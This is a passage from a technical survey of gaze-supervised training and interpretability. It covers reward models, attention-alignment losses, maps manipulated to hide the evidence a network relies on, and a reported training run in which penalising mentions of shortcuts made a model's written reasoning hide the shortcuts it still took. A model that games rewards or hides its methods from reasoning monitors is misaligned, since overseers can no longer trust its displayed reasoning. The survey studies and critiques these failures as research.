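| DPO, averaged gaze | 79.76% | 78.15% | 1.61 |
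| DPO, averaged gaze, counts only | 76.24% | 73.06% | 3.18 |

This looks like one of the better results for gaze training. The model improved most on unfamiliar sentences, where its drop in performance almost disappeared. Ordinary DPO had made the model worse, so the original model is the fairer baseline. The gain over that baseline was still 6.5 points on unfamiliar sentences.

But it's doubtful that the gain came from what gaze reveals about grammar. Different people read the two sentences, so pairing a slow reader with a fast one produces a large gaze difference even if the grammar affected neither. Averaging over all readers should cancel these personal differences and leave a cleaner signal, but it lowered accuracy. When the gaze data included only counts of fixations and other eye movements, averaging removed the whole advantage over the version without gaze.

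One possible explanation is that differences between individuals are larger than differences between averages, so individual gaze simply made the extra term stronger. Using 20 matches per pair also gave the model more training examples. Shuffling the gaze differences among the sentence pairs would test this, because it would keep their size and number but remove any link to the grammar. Bondar and colleagues don't report such a test.

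They also added generated gaze for 30 more sentence pairs to the averaged counts, and accuracy hardly changed (76.15% and 73.45%), but 30 pairs are too few to settle much. None of this work trains the same reward model on recorded gaze and on generated gaze for the same answers, which would compare the two directly.

### New prompts and a chatbot that pushes back

Reward models face two kinds of distribution shift. Users send prompts unlike those in the training data, and the chatbot's answers change as it trains. Training pushes the chatbot toward answers that score highly, including bad answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, and accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't reveal it, just as accuracy on recorded drives didn't reveal that the driving network relied on the dashboard light to decide when to brake.

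Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tested their OASST1-trained models on new kinds of prompts from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety. Mistral's accuracy rose from 41.2% with text alone to 60.5% with gaze, and the two Llama models rose from 46.9% and 50.9% to about 58%. Mistral scored lower on RewardBench than on OASST1, by 25 points without gaze and by 10.5 with it.

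The text-only model's 41.2% is worse than guessing, so the large gain is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Reversing all of that model's choices would give 58.8%, nearly as good as the gaze version. The text-only model must have learned some preference that RewardBench often penalizes, perhaps for length or style, and anything that weakened the preference would have raised the score. Random maps raised yes/no scores in visual question answering in much the same way. The test shows that the gain from GazeReward extends beyond its own dataset, but not that reading times caused it. Lee and colleagues tested their smoothed version only on the datasets it was trained on.

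Galliamov and colleagues ran the only test here under optimization. They trained chatbots against a GazeReward-style model, and also tried a second method that leaves the reward model alone and uses predicted reading times to divide its score among the tokens of the answer. If the whole answer scores *R* and token *i* has predicted reading time *t<sub>i</sub>*, the token receives

$$r_i = R\,\frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}.$$

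A token whose predicted reading time is one unit longer gets about 2.7 times as much of the credit or blame. But predicted reading time doesn't show which word was at fault. If an answer names the wrong city, the city's name gets a large share of the blame only because names take time to read, and a correct name in the same answer gets a similar share.

To check for reward hacking, they scored every chatbot with a separate reward model that was not used in training. The table shows how much that score improved and how many training steps it took to level off, averaged over three runs.

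| Reward | LLaMA, improvement | LLaMA, steps | Mistral, improvement | Mistral, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.09 | 41 | 1.21 | 53 |
| Gaze in the reward model | 1.19 | 28 | 1.10 | 29 |
| Score divided by reading time | 1.22 | 22 | 1.16 | 31 |

Gaze made training about 1.5 to 1.9 times faster, but the final scores differed by no more than the variation between runs. So the higher accuracy reported for GazeReward did not lead to better chatbots here. The speedup from dividing the score may not require gaze. Galliamov and colleagues mention an earlier method that divided the score according to the reward model's own attention and also sped up training, but they don't compare it with the gaze method or try dividing the score equally.

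The check for reward hacking was also weak. Training lasted about 100 steps, and the separate reward model matches human preferences on only 69% of pairs in one of the two datasets. If both reward models overrate long or confident answers, a chatbot that exploits this flaw will appear to improve on the check. Putting gaze in the reward model might even make exploitation easier, because the chatbot could learn wording that skews the predicted reading times. Dividing a fixed score among the tokens avoids that risk because the predicted reading times don't change the total. To find out whether gaze makes a reward model harder to exploit, researchers would have to keep training well past the point where the scores level off and ask people to judge the answers along the way.

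## Can a model match the map and still use other evidence?

An attention-alignment loss falls to zero when the model's map equals the human one. Even then, the model's actions can depend entirely on something people ignored, as a tiny invented network shows.

### A network with two patches

In a simple example, the view from a car is divided into two patches, one showing a traffic light and the other the brake indicator on the dashboard. The driver looks at the traffic light and ignores the indicator. The human map gives the traffic light patch 0.9 and the indicator patch 0.1, because the heat around a gaze point always spreads a little into nearby areas.

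A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. In every layer, each token can use attention to fetch information from the others. Let *b* be +1 when the indicator is on and −1 when it is off. In the first layer, the traffic-light token fetches *b* and stores it next to the color of the light. In the final layer, the network combines the two tokens with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. It reads *b* from the traffic-light token and nothing from the indicator token, so its output is

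$$y = 0.9\,b + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9\,b.$$

The car brakes if *y* is positive and drives on if it is negative.

| Traffic light | Indicator | Final attention | Output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | On | 0.9, 0.1 | +0.9 | Brake |
| Red | Off | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.9 | Drive on |
| Green | On | 0.9, 0.1 | +0.9 | Brake |
| Green | Off | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.9 | Drive on |

The attention matches the human map in every row, so the alignment loss is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.9) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1) = 0. But switching the indicator always flips the action, and changing the color of the light never does.

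Training would even favor this network over one that reads the traffic light. The alignment loss is zero for both, but the copying network has a lower imitation loss because the indicator matches the driver's braking every time in the recordings. The traffic light doesn't always match it, because drivers also brake for pedestrians and other cars.

Supervising a map that combines all the layers only partly closes this gap. Attention rollout makes such a map by multiplying the layers' attention weights together, assuming that half of each token's content is its own and half comes from the tokens it attends to. If the traffic-light token gives all its first-layer attention to the indicator, rollout gives the indicator 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55, which reveals the copying. But if the token gives the indicator only 2% of its attention and the model multiplies the fetched content by 50, the actions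 stay the same and rollout gives the indicator 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109, almost exactly its value in the human map.

Convolutional networks have a similar loophole, because each cell in a late layer draws on more of the image than the square it stands for. In a network with five layers of 3-by-3 filters, each halving the resolution, a cell in the last grid stands for a square 32 pixels wide but depends on a square 63 pixels wide, with nearly four times the area. Deeper networks draw on even wider areas. A cell over the traffic light can therefore respond to something beside the light, while the map shows activity only at the light.

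A matching map doesn't prove that a model uses the evidence the map highlights, but the example doesn't show that networks trained on gaze usually rely on other evidence. In GazeAct, wrong maps lowered the robot arms' success rate, so the training loss evidently changed more than the displayed map.

### Maps changed on purpose

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that a full-size network's map can fail to reflect the evidence the network uses. They imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race and sex. Instead of fixing the model, the developer retrains it so that the map shown to a regulator no longer highlights either feature. Heo and colleagues built such a model, and its accuracy was essentially unchanged.

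They did the same with three networks that recognize objects in photographs. Their loss adds a second term to the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{class} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_i - m\rVert_2^2,$$

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the network's map for image *i*, *d* is the number of values in the map, and *m* is a fixed target that highlights only the border of the image. With a gaze map in place of *m*, the second term is the squared-error loss that GABRIL uses.

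Heo and colleagues retrained three networks to move their Grad-CAM maps to the border of the image. This worked in 82% to 97% of 10,000 test images, depending on the network, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. In two of the networks, the researchers could also make the map for "elephant" highlight a fire truck elsewhere in the same picture.

They then tested whether a network whose map had changed also relied on different pixels. They retrained a network to hide the pixels that its original map had ranked highest, then disturbed the pixels of each image in order of importance and measured how quickly the prediction failed. When they used the original map's order, the retrained network failed almost exactly as the original network did, so it was still relying on the same places. Using the order from the retrained network's own map did less damage than disturbing pixels at random.

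Comparing several kinds of map would expose some of these changes. One method makes its map by tracing a prediction back through the layers. When the training targeted Grad-CAM instead, this map moved to the border in fewer than 6% of images. Another method averages the maps from many noisy copies of an image. Training the network to move that average lowered its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right answer is among its five best guesses, by about 10%. Heo and colleagues explain that the maps they manipulated all depend on gradients, which describe how the output responds to very small changes. Two networks can classify nearly every image the same way and still have very different gradients.

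In this experiment, the networks could match the target only by changing the map, because the border of a photograph doesn't help them recognize an elephant. Gaze usually marks useful evidence, so a gaze-trained network can also match its target by using that evidence. The experiment shows that networks can easily be trained to produce maps of almost any shape, which is a reason to distrust maps as proof of what a network uses, but it doesn't show that gaze-trained networks have misleading maps.

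A model's attention can also fail to match the evidence it uses without anyone intending it, as in the robot policies whose attention moved to the instruction even though the instruction did not control their actions.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied networks that read a text in order and then use attention to weight the words. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should give different outputs. Neither prediction held consistently. Jain and Wallace could often shuffle the weights, or replace them with weights as different as possible, and get nearly the same output. In one case the network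 gave a negative film review the same score with its attention on entirely different words.

Some of the examples are weaker evidence than they look. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reproduces one in which John and Sandra both travel to the garden. Moving the attention to the place where John went, which was irrelevant to the question, hardly changed the answer. But Sandra went to the same place, so a network that relied on the sentence about John would still have answered correctly.

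*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) disputes the conclusion. On some datasets, a network with its attention frozen did just as well as one that learned its weights. Learned attention wasn't needed on those datasets, so altering it without effect proves nothing. The paper then proposes testing whether learned weights contain anything useful by taking them from a trained network and fixing them in a simpler one that processes each word separately. The learned weights did well in this test. The artificially altered weights did so less reliably, according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022).

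This is a fair defense of attention weights that a network learned by itself, but it doesn't help much when the network was trained to match gaze. The test shows that the weights mark useful words. A human gaze map would probably pass too, since people tend to look at useful things, and a network trained to copy that map would pass whether or not it relied on those places. The survey suggests using attention weights to diagnose a model that focuses on the wrong parts of its input. That diagnosis is much less reliable once the weights have been trained to match a target.

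*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) is closest to the two-patch example. Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights of trained networks, so the networks never produced the misleading weights themselves. *Learning to Deceive* trained networks, including the language model BERT, to give little attention to a set of forbidden words, but the networks still relied on those words. People found the resulting maps more believable than maps from networks trained only to attend somewhere different. Gaze training may make this problem worse, because few maps would be more believable than one that resembles human gaze.

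### A vision transformer trained on fixations

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, tested what happens to a network's accuracy when its map becomes more like a human's. The network was ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer from Google. The human maps came from SALICON, which uses mouse movements as a proxy for eye movements on 10,000 training and 5,000 validation photographs.

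Knights trained only the attention layers, about a third of the network, with the loss

$$\mathcal L = \lVert c_{new} - c_{old}\rVert^2 + D_{KL},$$

where the divergence compares the network's rollout map with the human map. The vector *c* is the network's final summary of the image, from which a frozen last layer picks the answer. The first term keeps this summary close to that of the original network. As a control, Knights trained a second copy in which each photograph came with the human map of a different one.

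The real maps made the network's attention more humanlike than the shuffled maps did, on all five measures of similarity. Some of the network's behavior also changed slightly.

| Measure | Original | Shuffled maps | Real maps | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attention to living things | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Extra attention to small objects | −0.007 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| Spread of attention (bits) | 15.42 | 15.41 | 15.38 | 14.99 |

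The network moved about a tenth of the way toward human concentration and a seventh of the way toward the human preference for living things. The shuffled maps produced half of the shift toward living things.

Knights found no change in the network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on copies spoiled by fog, noise and other distortions, or on ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The Bayes factors in favor of no difference from the original network were 222, 243 and 89, respectively, and anything over 30 counts as very strong support.

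But the loss function trained the network to produce this result. If the final summary of an image is the same as before, the frozen last layer must give the same answer. The match is still informative because it carried over to test images that were different from the training images. However, the experiment changed the map while keeping behavior the same, so it can't show whether human-like attention would have made the network more accurate or robust.

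When the map moves but accuracy stays the same, the network may still rely on the same evidence as before, or it may rely on different evidence that happens to give the same number of right answers. The lack of a gain on ObjectNet slightly favors the first explanation, because a network that had stopped using backgrounds should have done better there. Altering the regions that people ignored could have separated the two explanations, but Knights didn't do this.

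The choice matters because Knights presents the more human-like map as an improvement in interpretability. Suppose the original network recognized a sheep partly from the grass, and its map showed the grass. If training moved the map to the sheep's face while the network still relied partly on the grass, the new map would be easier to understand but less accurate.

Knights gives two replies to the objection that the network merely learned to mimic where people look, but neither is convincing. The first is that the loss did not include living things or object size. But the human maps contain both preferences, so any network that moves toward those maps will pick them up. The second is that training reversed the network's preference for large objects, which seems to call for a deeper change. The reversal isn't evidence of one, because a preference that moves from −0.007 toward 0.030 has to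 pass through zero.

The same procedure failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Its similarity to human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that transformers are uniquely suited to this training because their attention is a separate component. However, Heo and colleagues changed ResNet-50's maps, and its accuracy fell by about 2 points. Knights's loss was probably just badly tuned, since it lowered the similarity it was meant to raise.

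A model can develop a human-like map without training on human maps. Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, trained a network called VITO to recognize which frames came from the same short video clip. VITO's attention matched the places people had clicked on as important slightly better than the map of a network trained on those clicks did (47.7 against 45.5). Ordinary training scored 34.4. The comparison is loose, since one map came from attention weights and the other from gradients. VITO also lost a little less accuracy as objects moved and changed through a video, 13.4 points against 15.3 for ordinary training. In this case a more human-like map accompanied better robustness, but learning from video could easily have caused both.

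Something similar has happened with written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures for this small run, which was not part of any production model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. As with a gaze loss, the training acted on what the model displayed, which then became a worse guide to what the model did. The two cases differ because gaze training imitates people instead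 of penalizing certain words. A gaze map often contains information about how to do the task properly, which a penalty on mentioning shortcuts does not, so actually following the map is more useful to a network.

### What each kind of training guarantees

We can use the two-patch network to compare the main methods by asking, for each one, how the indicator might still control the car.

| Method | What it ensures | How the indicator could still matter |
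|---|---|---|
| Loss on one layer's attention | That layer's map matches on the training images | An earlier layer copies the indicator |
| Hiding ignored regions in training only | The network can't learn from the indicator while it is hidden | Later training on whole images brings the shortcut back |
| Penalizing responses to changes in ignored regions | The changes tried in training have little effect | A larger change, or a new image |
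| Hiding ignored regions in use as well | The hidden pixels can't affect the action | The indicator affects the choice of what to hide |

Blackout training, as in GazeRIB, belongs in the second row. A network that never sees the indicator can't learn to copy it. But this training doesn't teach the network to ignore the indicator when it appears later. GazeRIB's second stage also trains the final layers on whole images, where a shortcut is available again.

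The third row covers methods of very different strength. The contrastive blurring of Biswas and colleagues only requires that blurring the ignored regions matter less than blurring the watched ones. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) goes much further and trains against the worst small change anywhere in the ignored region:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa} \ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big].$$

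Here *f* is the network with weights θ, ℓ is the ordinary loss, and *m* is 1 where people marked a pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. ε can change each irrelevant pixel by up to κ. The method acts on the network's output, so copying the indicator in an early layer doesn't help.

One version of the method can prove that no allowed change to the pixels will alter the network's answer. It passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network and calculates the range of each output. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the answer can't change. The paper recommends this version only for small networks with fewer than four layers.

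Even a proof covers only changes up to κ. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the score for braking rises by 2 times the indicator's brightness, and the decision flips if the score moves by 1. With κ = 0.1, the indicator can move the score by at most 0.2, so the network passes. But switching the indicator on moves the score by 2 and flips the decision. The proof also needs a human map for each image it covers, and there are no human maps for the images the network sees in use.

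Removing the pixels when the model is in use as well gives the strongest guarantee, but the indicator can still influence what gets removed, as with the robots that crop their view. The guarantee also doesn't cover misleading evidence inside the visible region, such as the scanner contrast that Viviano and colleagues warn about.

### Altering what people ignored

The most decisive test is still to alter only what people ignored. Take a trained network and a set of images it hasn't seen, make such a change to each image, and count how often the action changes:

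$$F_{ignored} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[\pi(o_i') \ne \pi(o_i)\big],$$

where *o<sub>i</sub>* is the original image, *o<sub>i</sub>′* is the altered one, and the bracket counts 1 if the two actions differ. For steering angles or robot movements, the size of the difference can replace the count. Then do the same for the places people did look, which gives *F*<sub>watched</sub>. The second number is necessary because a policy that always does the same thing has an *F*<sub>ignored</sub> of zero.

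In the two-patch network, switching the indicator changes the action every time, and changing the color of the light never does. *F*<sub>ignored</sub> is therefore 100% and *F*<sub>watched</sub> is 0%, the reverse of what you would expect from the perfectly matched map.

The alterations have to be realistic. Blacking out a region produces an image unlike anything in training, and a network might react to its strangeness. Heo and colleagues' pixel test may share this weakness. Switching the indicator on or off, or replacing one shop sign with another, is better. The alterations should also leave the right action unchanged.

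If gaze training taught a policy to rely on better evidence, its *F*<sub>ignored</sub> should be lower than that of the same policy trained without gaze or with shuffled gaze. If *F*<sub>ignored</sub> is the same for all three but their maps differ, gaze training changed only the maps. If real and shuffled gaze lower *F*<sub>ignored</sub> equally, the benefit is regularization.

This also takes much less work than counting successes. With 1,000 images from separate recordings, a fall in *F*<sub>ignored</sub> from 20% to 15% would be about three standard errors. GazeAct ran 1,800 physical trials per policy, and the standard error on the change in how much success dropped under shift was still about 3 points. Single images can't show how small errors add up as a policy drives, so a simulator should repeat the alterations during whole drives.
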